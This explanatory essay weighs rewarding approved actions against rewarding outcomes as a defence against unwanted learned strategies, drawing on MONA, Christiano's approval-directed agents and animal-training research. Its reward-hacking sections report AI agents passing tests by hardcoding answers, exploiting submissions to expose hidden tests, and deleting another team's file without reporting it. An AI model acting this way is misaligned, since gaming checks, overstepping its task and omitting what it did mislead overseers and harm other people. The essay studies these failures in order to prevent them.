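# Whether rewarding approved actions rather than outcomes prevents unintended learned strategies

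## What does it mean to reward an action rather than an outcome?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule gives the action a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The designer chooses what the reward depends on. Under outcome reward, it depends on what the system's actions bring about, such as a won game or a year's profit. Under approval reward, an overseer (a person, a group or another model) judges each action without seeing its results, and that judgement sets the reward. Some AI safety researchers propose approval reward to keep AI systems from learning long, unwanted plans that happen to score well. Evidence relevant to this proposal comes from a century of work on conditioning and training animals, and from much more recent experiments on AI systems.

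A homeowner who hires a roofer has the same choice. She can pay him the whole sum in spring if no water has come through the ceiling, or she can have a surveyor inspect each stage and pay for the underlay, the chimney flashing and the tiles as the surveyor approves them. If she pays for the result, she leaves the method to the roofer, who may know things about roofs that the surveyor doesn't. He also has a reason to repaint a damp ceiling the day before she comes to look. If she pays by stage, he gains nothing by repainting, because his pay doesn't depend on the ceiling. But he is now paid for whatever the surveyor can recognise as good work, so if the surveyor knows little about flashing, the flashing may be bad.

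*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, describes an AI adviser for business decisions. In the outcome-based version, the adviser makes choices about trades, product launches and hiring, and training strengthens the choices that look good in hindsight, judged by business returns or some other long-term metric. In the process-based version, the adviser learns to imitate choices that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly. Imitation is not quite the same as reward, but the example still shows the relevant difference, which is that only outcome-based training has to wait for the results of a choice.

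### Reward, return and horizon

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions: what it does, or how likely it is to do it, given what it observes. Most reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward, with later rewards usually counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, the discounted return from that step is

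$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps after an action adds $10 \times 0.9^5$, or about 5.9, to that action's return. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it adds about 0.3, and with $\gamma = 0$ it adds nothing.

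The optimization horizon is how many steps of reward count when training adjusts an action. A designer can shorten it by lowering $\gamma$ or by cutting the sum off after a fixed number of terms. In myopic training, only one term remains, so $G_t = r_t$ and training evaluates each action only by its immediate reward.

What the reward is based on is a separate choice from the horizon, which is how many steps of future reward training counts. Suppose an overseer rates each action immediately, but training sums the ratings over a hundred steps. An early action that makes the overseer easier to please later will have a high return, even if the overseer rated it poorly at the time. Conversely, if a chess program is rewarded only for the game's outcome and has a horizon of one step, only the final move is rewarded, so the program learns nothing about openings. Approval therefore guards against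 long unwanted plans only if the horizon is also short, and the overseer's foresight must then provide the guidance that distant rewards would otherwise give. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method that combines a short horizon with approval from an overseer who considers long-term consequences.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designer would not want. For coding agents, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that it happens because training scores are mostly proxies, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and passing tests for working code. In an early example, a boat in a racing game kept circling to collect power-ups and never finished the race. Today's coding agents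 sometimes write the answers to automated tests into the program.

That last trick is a single-step hack if the reward is given for the submitted program, because the whole hack fits inside one rewarded action. Single-step hacks also occur when the reward is a form of approval. Rogero recounts how OpenAI built a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers, to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality. Answers scored higher if they mentioned goblins or similar creatures. The chatbot learned to mention them, OpenAI used its outputs to tune new models, and the habit spread through several versions. The reward model judged the text itself rather than its effects, and a quirk in its scoring was enough to produce the habit.

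A multi-step hack needs several actions that work together, and the early ones may earn nothing by themselves. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR reported, in Rogero's account, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. Such a submission is useful mainly because a later one can make use of the tests. METR saw this in an evaluation, but if it happened in training with a long horizon and a reward for the final score, training would strengthen the early exploit along with everything else that led to the score. With a horizon of one step and an overseer reading each submission, the exploit would be rewarded only if the overseer approved of the submission containing it. Myopic training on approval is aimed at multi-step hacks like this one, and it prevents single-step hacks only to the extent that the overseer can catch them.

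Telling a model not to cheat has had weak effects. Rogero reproduces a METR table from June 2025 in which reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts under the original prompt. The rate stayed at 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and rose to 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on the same test. In one case Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free up space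 in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%), but nowhere near wide enough to account for the gap between Astra and Flash. The scores describe finished models, so we can't tell from them which kind of reward produced the low or high rates.

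### The same learning in animals

Operant conditioning, which psychologists study, is a close relative of reinforcement learning in which the consequences of a behaviour change how often it occurs. In a standard experiment, a hungry rat presses a lever and receives a food pellet. The pellet is a reinforcer only if it makes the rat press the lever more often, regardless of how much the rat enjoys it. In machine learning, by contrast, a reward is a number that the designer specifies in advance, and it is still a reward if the learner's behaviour doesn't change.

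Contingency is the degree to which the reinforcer depends on the behaviour. It is strong when a rat gets food pellets only after pressing a lever, and absent when pellets drop just as often while the rat sits still. Extinction is the decline of the behaviour once the reinforcer stops following it.

A lever wired to a pellet dispenser resembles outcome reward, because the rat gets a pellet however it manages to press the lever. A dog trainer who gives a treat when the dog's posture looks right is doing something closer to approval reward. But the treat is itself an outcome for the dog, and nothing guarantees that the dog will care about good posture rather than treats.

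### Where the proposal came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, first set out the AI version of the idea in the mid-2010s. *Approval directed agents*, a copy of his essay on the Arbital wiki, describes a machine, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything in practice, because Arthur predicts his ratings.

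Christiano acknowledges that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how well Arthur can perform. A chess program of this kind plays the moves that Hugh would think good, which may not be the good moves. Christiano answers that the imagined Hugh can be much stronger than the real one, with a long time to think and the help of computers and assistants. Hugh can also rate small internal decisions, such as which lines of play to explore, and let those decisions determine the final move. Arthur can then help build a better overseer for his successor.

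Christiano expected approval-directed behaviour to be "easier to define and more robust to errors" than the pursuit of a goal. Judging a powerful enough agent by outcomes would require an overseer able to evaluate the entire future. Judging only the next action is much easier, and developers can begin with simple overseers and simple agents and scale up both. The case for robustness is that small mistakes in the specification are easier to catch. If an apathetic overseer rates actions only superficially, the agent behaves half-heartedly, and people soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a motive to hide the mistake, since a correction would interfere with the goal.

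This argument rests on a thought experiment involving a mild error, in which the overseer's boredom leads to dull work. It is a worse problem if the overseer, Hugh, rates certain actions highly because he misunderstands them. Christiano grants that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find those actions and take them. He proposes that theाagent, Arthur, also follow Hugh's approval in its internal reasoning steps, so that it would not look for such errors.

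Christiano wants Hugh, the overseer, to rate an action higher when he expects better consequences from it. The rating depends on Hugh's forecast, not on what happens afterward. The scale he uses also matters. Suppose Arthur, the agent, is about to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. To prevent this, Hugh could rate crossing highly only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He could also make the ratings reflect the stakes. If unnecessary caution does little harm, stopping might earn 0.995 whether or not the bridge is safe, while crossing earns 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it collapses. Stopping then has the higher expected rating, 0.995 to 0.99.

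In 2022, Ought widened the theme from single actions to whole systems, crediting Christiano and the machine-learning researcher Jonathan Uesato with most of the ideas. Ought defines a process-based system as one built from task steps that humans can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning in each step. An outcome-based system is optimized end to end, with supervision of final results. These are two ends of a spectrum, and Ought expects most real systems to fall somewhere between them. A process-based system requires more than approval reward does, because an overseer can approve an action without having broken the task into intelligible parts.

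Ought gives two reasons for preferring process. First, some of the most valuable tasks, such as forecasting over decades or setting policy, don't produce outcomes soon enough to train on. Second, outcome measures only partly separate things that seem good from things that are good, and a capable enough system will exploit the difference if that is easier than doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. Ought acknowledges, however, that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that it beat hand-structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

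### The training signal and the trained learner

The case for approval combines two claims: that the training signal no longer rewards distant results, and that the trained learner no longer pursues them. Anyone with access to the training set-up can check much of the first claim. If the horizon is one step and the overseer rates each action before its results exist, the sum that adjusts the action contains no term for those results. The results can still affect later ratings, because the overseer may learn from them. The second claim is a prediction about what the learner will be like after training, which can't be settled by inspecting the formula.

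Someone rewarded for actions may still pursue an outcome. A roofer paid for each stage a surveyor approves, rather than for a dry ceiling in spring, may still want the ceiling dry, out of pride or because he hopes for work from the neighbours. He may plan his stages to keep it dry, and the surveyor may approve every one of them.

Christiano's Arthur avoids the difficulty because he is defined as choosing the action with the highest expected rating. Training doesn't guarantee that a system will choose this way. In the Arbital text, Christiano makes this point about agents found by black-box search, which means trying out many candidates and keeping those whose behaviour scores well, with little insight into how they work. Agents that maximized reported approval in the test cases might not do so in general, he writes, just as humans don't reliably maximize their reproductive fitness although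 evolution selected them for it. He said that probably his most important open question was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. In a later note he took back some of this pessimism and judged that black-box search, or the gradient descent that trains today's neural networks, could probably produce approval-directed agents. His main priority was still to handle that case or find out exactly what stood in the way.

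A trained learner has myopic cognition if it does not itself plan for later results or care about them. Developers use myopic training in the hope of producing this property. But a learner could earn approval at every step either because it has learned the overseer's standards for single actions or because it is working toward a distant result that the overseer happens to like. As long as these two kinds of learner act alike in training, they receive the same rewards, so the rewards cannot be used to distinguish them.

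## What happens when each step in the right direction is rewarded?

An untrained puppy never sits still for half a minute, so a trainer can't teach it to do so by waiting for that to happen and then giving it a treat. Animal trainers instead use shaping, in which they reward a crude version of the behaviour, wait until the animal produces it reliably, and then require slightly more. An overseer who approves each sensible action of an AI system also rewards steps instead of a finished result, so the successes and failures of shaping are relevant to approval reward.

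### How trainers shape a behaviour

Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, used a precise schedule to teach shelter puppies to sit and stay. At first, a puppy earned a piece of hot dog for sitting for one second. The requirement rose by three seconds after three successes in a row and dropped by three seconds after two failures in a row. Each puppy had at most 50 trials.

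Under this schedule, easier behavior stops earning a reward when the requirement rises. Once the puppy has to sit for seven seconds, a one-second sit no longer earns any hot dog. But the rule for failures could in principle be exploited, because a puppy with enough foresight could stand up early twice whenever the requirement rose and keep earning hot dog for short sits.

Longer tasks need a behaviour chain, a series of different behaviours in which each one sets up the next. Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, built such a chain in 28 young Labradors, which had to find a box containing a target smell and sit in front of it. The dogs first learned to sit on command, then to put their noses into a hole in a box, and to hold still for two seconds at the right one of three boxes. Next they had to sit facing the right one of five,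 and later to ignore boxes holding other things, such as a rubber glove. In the last stage, a dog searched the row off the leash, sat facing the right box within three seconds of sniffing it, and stayed there for at least two. By then, only the whole response counted as correct. Trainers can also teach the last behaviour first and work backwards, so that the animal always moves on to a part it already knows.

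### Telling the animal which action earned the reward

Shaping depends on timing. If a dog sits at the right box and the ball arrives three seconds later, the dog may have turned to look at the trainer in the meantime, and the ball may strengthen the looking. Lazarowski and colleagues describe this as a common problem in detection work. (When a reward strengthens a behaviour that merely happened to come before it, psychologists speak of superstitious reinforcement.)

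Many trainers therefore use a marker, a brief signal that shows the animal which action earned the reward. The best known is the clicker, a small metal noisemaker. The trainer first sounds it just before giving food, perhaps 20 times, until the animal learns that a click means food. After that, the trainer clicks at the moment of the right action and can take a few seconds to deliver the food.

Researchers disagree about what the click does. *How clicker training works*, a 2016 review, sets out three possibilities: the click may have become rewarding in itself through its link with food, which makes it a conditioned reinforcer; it may mark the action by drawing attention to it; or it may bridge the gap until the food comes. The review concludes that clickers probably work as conditioned reinforcers and may do the other two things as well. The difference between rewarding an action and marking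 it matters for approval reward, because an animal that finds clicks rewarding has a reason to collect as many as it can, whereas one that takes a click as information about an action does not.

The case for markers looks strongest when food is delayed. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities*, a study of miniature pigs, cites an experiment in which rats had to learn to tell two things apart. Rats that got an immediate signal that food was coming needed about 20 trials, while rats that waited five seconds for food with no signal needed a median of 580.

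Tests on pets and working animals have given weaker results. Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Click?*, reviewed 34 studies of clickers and similar signals and could combine six of them, covering 23 dogs, horses and goats, in a meta-analysis. They found an effect of 0.77, medium by the usual benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means that the animals' scores during training never overlapped with their scores before it. Because the comparison was with a period of no training, the result shows that clicks plus food can teach an animal something, but it can't separate the effect of the click from that of the food.

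To test whether a click helps, researchers need a group trained with food alone. Gilchrist and colleagues ran three experiments comparing food alone, food with a click and food with a spoken sound, each with 25 to 30 puppies per group. The clicker group never did significantly better than the food-only group. In the sit-and-stay experiment, the food-only puppies did better than those that heard the spoken sound, with the clicker group in between. Dorey, Blandina and Udell had also taught puppies to stay, using seven shaping steps (*Clicker training does not enhance learning in mixed-breed shelter puppies (Canis familiaris)*, 2020). Gilchrist and colleagues report that in that study, puppies trained with food alone got significantly further than those trained with the clicker.

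Lazarowski and colleagues did find a benefit. All their dogs worked for a ball, and half also heard a click. The two groups were level in every training stage until the last, when the clicker dogs needed 36 trials on average and the others needed 68. In a later test, the clicker dogs faced the right box on 92% of trials, compared with 69% for the others, and sat about nine centimetres closer to it. They were no better at finding the smell. So the click seems to have improved how the dogs reported the smell more than it helped them detect it.

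Delay may explain why this study came out differently. In the last stage, the trainer stood about 2.5 metres from the boxes, and the click came after one second, while the ball took three to four seconds to reach the dog. A puppy sitting next to a person holding hot dog needs a click less. This explanation isn't fully satisfying, because in one of Gilchrist and colleagues' experiments the puppies had to touch a cone at increasing distances from the trainer, and the clicker still made no significant difference.

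In a final session of ten trials, the trainer withheld the ball from all the detection dogs but still clicked for those trained with the clicker. These dogs signalled the target on 98% of trials, while the others did so on 85% and got worse as the session went on. A sign of approval can thus sustain a behaviour for a while without the ball, but ten trials is a short time, and the click had got its value from the ball. *Clicker training for dogs*, a paper from Vetmeduni Vienna, found that rewarding only some clicks harmed dogs' welfare.

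### Rewards that make a detour worthwhile

Even if rewards are perfectly timed, a learner that gets a reward for every step forward may be able to collect more by undoing its progress and making it again.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary dog, Fido. His owner wants him to walk up the garden path and into the house, so she gives him a biscuit each time he moves along the path toward the door. Fido learns to go indoors if he takes the biscuits to mean "that was right", but if he just wants biscuits, he learns to keep walking up and down the path and never goes in.

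A computer program had done much the same two decades earlier. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they gave the agent extra reward for progress toward the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly.

Some arithmetic shows when a loop pays. Suppose a learner stands three steps from a door, each step toward the door earns 1, each step back earns 0, and the episode ends when the learner goes in. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the door is worth

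$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 = 2.71$$

Stepping forward and back for ever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

Pacing is worth almost twice as much as arriving. The learner can do even better by walking to within one step of the door and pacing there, which is worth 5.74. An onlooker would think it had nearly learned the task.

The owner could try to fix this with a bonus for going in. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus must exceed about 3.7 for going in to be the better choice. At 0.99 it must exceed about 49, because the learner places more value on the future rewards from pacing. She could instead penalize each step back. At 0.9, a penalty of a little over 0.71 is enough, and as the discount factor approaches 1, the required penalty approaches the full value of a step forward.

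Lowering the discount factor also works. In this example, the learner chooses the door once the factor falls below about 0.62. At 0, it compares only the immediate rewards, 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so it always steps forward.

Real teachers' feedback can create such loops. Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked 39 people online to help train cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles, with a path running up one side and across the top to a house, and a garden in the remaining corner. Each person saw 24 dogs make one move each, and responded to every move on a scale from a mild shock (scored as −1) to a few treats (+1). On average, a dog that went most of the way along the path, then cut down through the garden and returned to the start, would have collected a net reward of 1.20.

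The participants understood the dog's point of view. Thirty-five of the 39 said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. Based on answers like these, 36 had set up at least one loop that they themselves thought a dog would like.

The habit weakened slowly with practice. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 37 people trained a single dog that improved over a week of game days, whatever they did. On the eighth day the dog walked the circuit, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a net reward for it. In a longer version in the 2019 study, the dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row before it walked the circuit. By then the average net reward was 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, though people still rewarded the intermediate steps.

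The dogs in these two experiments followed a script. In another experiment, Ho and colleagues had 180 people train dogs that learned from the feedback. Some dogs were run by standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which are designed to collect as much reward as possible over time. Others treated each response as evidence about which behaviour the teacher had in mind. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned to go into the house. The first kind tended to stay on the path, where they kept earning praise. Their teachers did not cut back the rewards for intermediate steps, and even gave slightly more to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting those rewards.

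Every type of algorithm, including the reward collectors, learned the task when the researchers simulated a teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps backward or into the garden. The problem came from the way people naturally use praise. These experiments are good evidence about teachers, but because all the dogs were software, they can't show how often a living dog finds and uses such a loop.

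A reward learned from human judgements can contain the same mistake. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People compared short clips of play, and a program inferred from their choices how much reward each situation deserved. The resulting agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. People had presumably preferred clips that ended near the top because of what could come next, but the program assigned high reward to being at the top itself.

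Van Roy shows that even a small error of this kind can be ruinous. In his example, the final goal gives a large reward $M$ but the learner can reach it only once in a long while, and the stage just before it gives a small penalty. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives that stage $M/20$ instead. A learner that stays there earns $M/20$ at every step, while one that completes the task earns $M$ plus $M/20$ once per round trip. If a round trip takes more than 21 steps, the learner earns more by staying put, which is the worst thing it could do under the true reward.

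### Two ways to close the loop

The first cure leaves the learner's long horizon alone and changes the step rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state $s$ (every situation the learner can be in) a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might measure how close it is to the goal. In the notation of the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is

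$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The learner receives this on top of the ordinary reward for the task. Moving to a better state brings a gain, and moving back takes the gain away again. Over a path of $n$ steps, each state in the middle enters the discounted sum twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except the two ends:

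$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k F(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1}) = \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the path is a loop, $s_n$ and $s_0$ are the same state, so the total is zero without discounting. With discounting, the first term shrinks toward zero as the path gets longer, so every endless path from the same start has the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$. A path that ends at the goal also has that total if the goal's potential is zero.

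In the walk to the door, let the potential be 0 at the door and fall by 1 for each step away from it, and keep the discount at 0.9. The three steps to the door now earn 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which comes to 3 after discounting. A learner that paces endlessly between the first two positions earns 1.2 for each step forward and loses 0.7 for each step back, which also comes to 3 after discounting. The extra rewards therefore no longer favour either course, and if going through the door carries any reward of its own, however small, going through it earns more in total than pacing.

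Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, unless it only rescales the original reward. They traced several known failures of shaping to these other kinds of reward.

Potential-based shaping can help guide a learner, but the reward for the outcome still determines which policy is best. This is fine if the designer has specified the outcome correctly. If cheating is the best policy under the original reward, it is still the best policy after shaping, because the theorem applies to good and bad policies alike. So potential-based shaping removes the loops that step rewards create, but it doesn't prevent reward hacking that was already worthwhile.

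The second solution keeps the teacher's feedback the same but shortens the learner's planning horizon. Ho and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a learner that collects rewards can behave differently from one that treats them as judgments of single actions only if the first learner takes future feedback into account. With a discount factor of zero, Fido ignores the biscuits he could earn later by going back to the start of the path.

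Systems that learn from human feedback have handled this differently. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system by Thomaz and Breazeal that added a person's feedback to the ordinary reward and maximized the discounted total, which leaves room for loops. The paper's own method builds on TAMER, a framework by Knox and Stone in which the agent learns only from human reward, by modelling it. If such an agent picks the action its model scores highest, it is using a discount factor of zero.

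MONA's one-step horizon also avoids double counting. A far-sighted overseer's approval already includes her forecast of what will follow, so a learner that adds up her approvals over many steps counts the same future repeatedly. This error left the game agent on its ladder.

A zero discount leaves the learner with no reason to choose the right step if the teacher rewards other steps equally, however. In the first experiment with the cartoon dogs, about two-fifths of the teachers rewarded the dog for being on the path, whichever way it was walking. A learner that considers only immediate reward then has no reason to prefer walking toward the house over walking away from it. It can still pace up and down, because it is indifferent to direction rather than because it is trying to collect more praise. Short-sighted learning therefore depends on the teacher's ability to tell the right step from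 a merely acceptable one at every point along the way.

The two fixes don't work together, either. With $\gamma = 0$, the shaping formula reduces to $-\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action the learner could take and so gives it no guidance. A designer has to either keep the learner maximizing the outcome or rely on the overseer's judgement of each step.

### Markers for language models

*Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests how AI developers might use animal trainers' methods. The proposals are untested. The author is a neuroscientist with 20 years' experience training rats and mice, but isn't an AI researcher and acknowledges that some of the ideas may already be widely used.

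One proposal is to use the marker in training language models. People who rate a model's answers often give a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down to the whole response. They could instead mark the word or passage in the model's written reasoning where it went right or wrong. The neuroscientist also proposes re-dos, in which the trainer would penalize a bad answer, return the model to the point just before it went wrong, let it try again, and reward a better attempt. Or the rater could pick a better continuation from the ten that the model had ranked as next most likely. A third idea, the author's favourite, is to start such training very early, as soon as a model shows any recognisably good or bad behaviour, much like puppy classes.

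The animal evidence gives the marker proposal some support. Clicks seem to help most when the reward comes late, and grading a long response only once creates a similar problem, because the grade doesn't show which of several hundred steps earned it. But the comparison is loose, because a dog has to work out which action earned the reward, whereas in a language model the training algorithm determines how credit is divided among the steps.

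Marking passages could also recreate the problem with Fido's biscuits. If training adds up the marks over a whole response, a model might score higher by making a mistake and then correcting it than by being right the first time. Re-dos have the same weakness if the reward for the second attempt also reinforces the first. Developers could avoid this by letting each mark affect only its own passage, but then the rater has to recognise a good passage without seeing where it leads.

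## Which behaviour does a reward strengthen?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier behaviour a reward should strengthen. When a trainer clicks to reward a dog for sitting, the dog may also be panting, leaning to the left and watching the door, and the click follows all of these just as closely. The problem arises with both outcome reward and approval reward, because in both cases the reward follows many behaviours besides the one the trainer has in mind.

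### Skinner's pigeons

The psychologist B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) is a well-known demonstration that a reward can strengthen behaviour that did not produce it. Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

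Six of the eight pigeons developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird made two or three counter-clockwise turns between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it.

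Skinner's explanation was accidental timing. A bird happens to be doing something when the food appears, so it tends to do it again. If the next food comes soon enough, the bird will probably be repeating the action when it arrives, which strengthens the habit further. An interval of 15 seconds worked very well, and a minute worked much less well. Skinner reasoned that during a long wait the bird does more varied things and also performs its ritual more often without getting food.

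Once a ritual had formed, it could last a long time. One pigeon, fed every minute regardless of what it did, came to hop from its right foot to its left. After Skinner stopped the feeding, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping almost ceased. When the feeding resumed, so did the hopping. Skinner then extinguished the habit a second time and resumed feeding, and the bird began walking around the cage instead, as we would expect if the ritual depends on chance.

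### A closer look at the birds

Skinner's report was mostly informal. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that it leaves out the number of sessions and the method for identifying the birds' responses, among other details. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's experiment with much more careful records. They gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds. Each pigeon had between 72 and 137 daily sessions, and an observer pressed buttons to record when each of 16 kinds of behaviour occurred.

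The birds' behaviour fell into two classes. Interim activities came soon after a feeding, when no more food was due. They varied from bird to bird and included turning, flapping and moving along the wall. The terminal response came later in the interval and usually continued until the food arrived. In all four birds, it eventually became pecking at the wall that held the feeder. When two of these birds later had to peck a lighted key to get food, the overall pattern of their behaviour changed little.

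The switch to pecking contradicts Skinner's account. If food strengthens whatever comes just before it, the behaviour that most often comes just before food should become dominant. In the early sessions, three of the four birds most often had their heads in the feeder opening just before food. Then they abruptly stopped and pecked the wall instead. Bird 49 did not peck in its first seven sessions and, according to Steele, spent more than 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the feeder. It switched to pecking in the eighth session.

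Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that pecking, which is how a pigeon eats grain, had become associated with the time when grain was due. This resembles the way Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food. They did not think this explanation could cover every case, and one bird kept its head in the feeder until they changed its feeding schedule.

Timberlake and Lucas, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), ran nine further experiments, mostly with four pigeons at a time and food every 15 seconds. In the first, the birds were behaving almost identically within two sessions. They often circled away from the feeder after eating, then came back to its wall, where they bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched at it with their feet. They never pecked it. The similarity is hard to attribute to chance, and the absence of pecking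 does not fit the 1971 explanation well. Some pecking appeared in a different breed and after longer training, but it was never common.

Several of these experiments tested accidental timing directly:

- Two pigeons learned to peck the wall for food, and two learned to turn in circles, before the free food began. The trained behaviour therefore started with a high chance of coming just before food, but it declined rapidly as the usual movements at the wall took over.
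- Four birds went through 12 sessions without food and then returned to the free schedule. They resumed their old movements, whereas Skinner's pigeon had found a new one.
- Four others lost their food whenever they lingered near the feeder wall. All of them took up the wall movements anyway, and one kept going despite the cost. The rest changed to standing off to one side or circling, which other pigeons had also done when food was free.

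When Timberlake and Lucas moved the feeder to the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around the centre with their heads toward the ground, as pigeons do when looking for scattered seed. The researchers concluded that frequent food triggers parts of a pigeon's ordinary foraging. The same tendency can disrupt trained behaviour, a problem known as instinctive drift. They also recognised most of Skinner's rituals among the movements they saw, and thought he had described the differences between his birds but missed what the birds had in common.

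### What survives of superstitious reinforcement

There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that behaviour which once earned a reward can continue after the reward no longer depends on it. Neuringer (1970), in *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements*, found that after pigeons had earned food with their first three pecks at a key, free food kept them pecking. Gleeson and colleagues obtained the same result in 1989.

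Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, chose a response that pigeons were unlikely to make without training. Cameras tracked each bird's head, and a computer defined the target, an invisible sphere three centimetres across near the back of the cage. None of the three birds put its head there when food came regardless of what it did. They then learned to do so for food, after which food again came regardless of their behaviour. After 20 to 33 more sessions, they still tended to set off toward the target after a feeding, though one did so less consistently, and they returned to the feeder wall before the next food came. The habit had partly survived, but at the time when the next food was furthest away. Eldridge and colleagues suggested that it survived as the first link in a chain of behaviour that ended in food.

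Researchers disagree about how common such persistence is. Eldridge and colleagues describe the typical finding as a habit that continues at a reduced level. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, call the effect "rare and fleeting". They point out that pecking in many of the older studies fell almost to zero once food was free. Some of the studies where it continued also used coloured or flashing lights. The lights could explain the pecking, because pigeons will peck a lighted key that regularly comes before food, even if pecking earns them nothing.

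The human evidence for accidental reinforcement is no stronger. In one experiment that Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, 20 students could pull three levers while rewards arrived on a timer, and only three developed consistent superstitious behaviour. Therapists also give attention, snacks or breaks on a timer to people who injure themselves or behave disruptively. This usually reduces the behaviour, though it should entrench it fairly often if accidental reinforcement were powerful.

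However, reward does seem to strengthen other behaviours at first, besides the one that earned it. Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, studied this in mice whose dopamine neurons they could activate with light. These neurons release dopamine after an unexpected reward, and the dopamine strengthens the behaviour that led to the reward. A motion sensor recorded each mouse as it moved freely, and a program sorted its movements into about 34 actions. The researchers picked one action and triggered a burst of dopamine every time the mouse performed it.

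The chosen action became more frequent within 10 to 15 bursts, as did actions that resembled it and actions that happened to come in the few seconds before the burst. Actions that typically came afterwards did not become more frequent. As the pairings continued, the extra actions became less frequent and the mice settled on the one that worked.

In a harder version, the dopamine burst came only after two particular actions in the right order, with any amount of other behaviour in between. Fourteen of 15 mice learned this. Those that naturally performed the two actions far apart in time took longer, and they refined the second action, which was closer to the reward, before the first. A dopamine burst isn't quite the same as a food reward, but the experiment shows that credit first spreads back over a few seconds of behaviour and then narrows.

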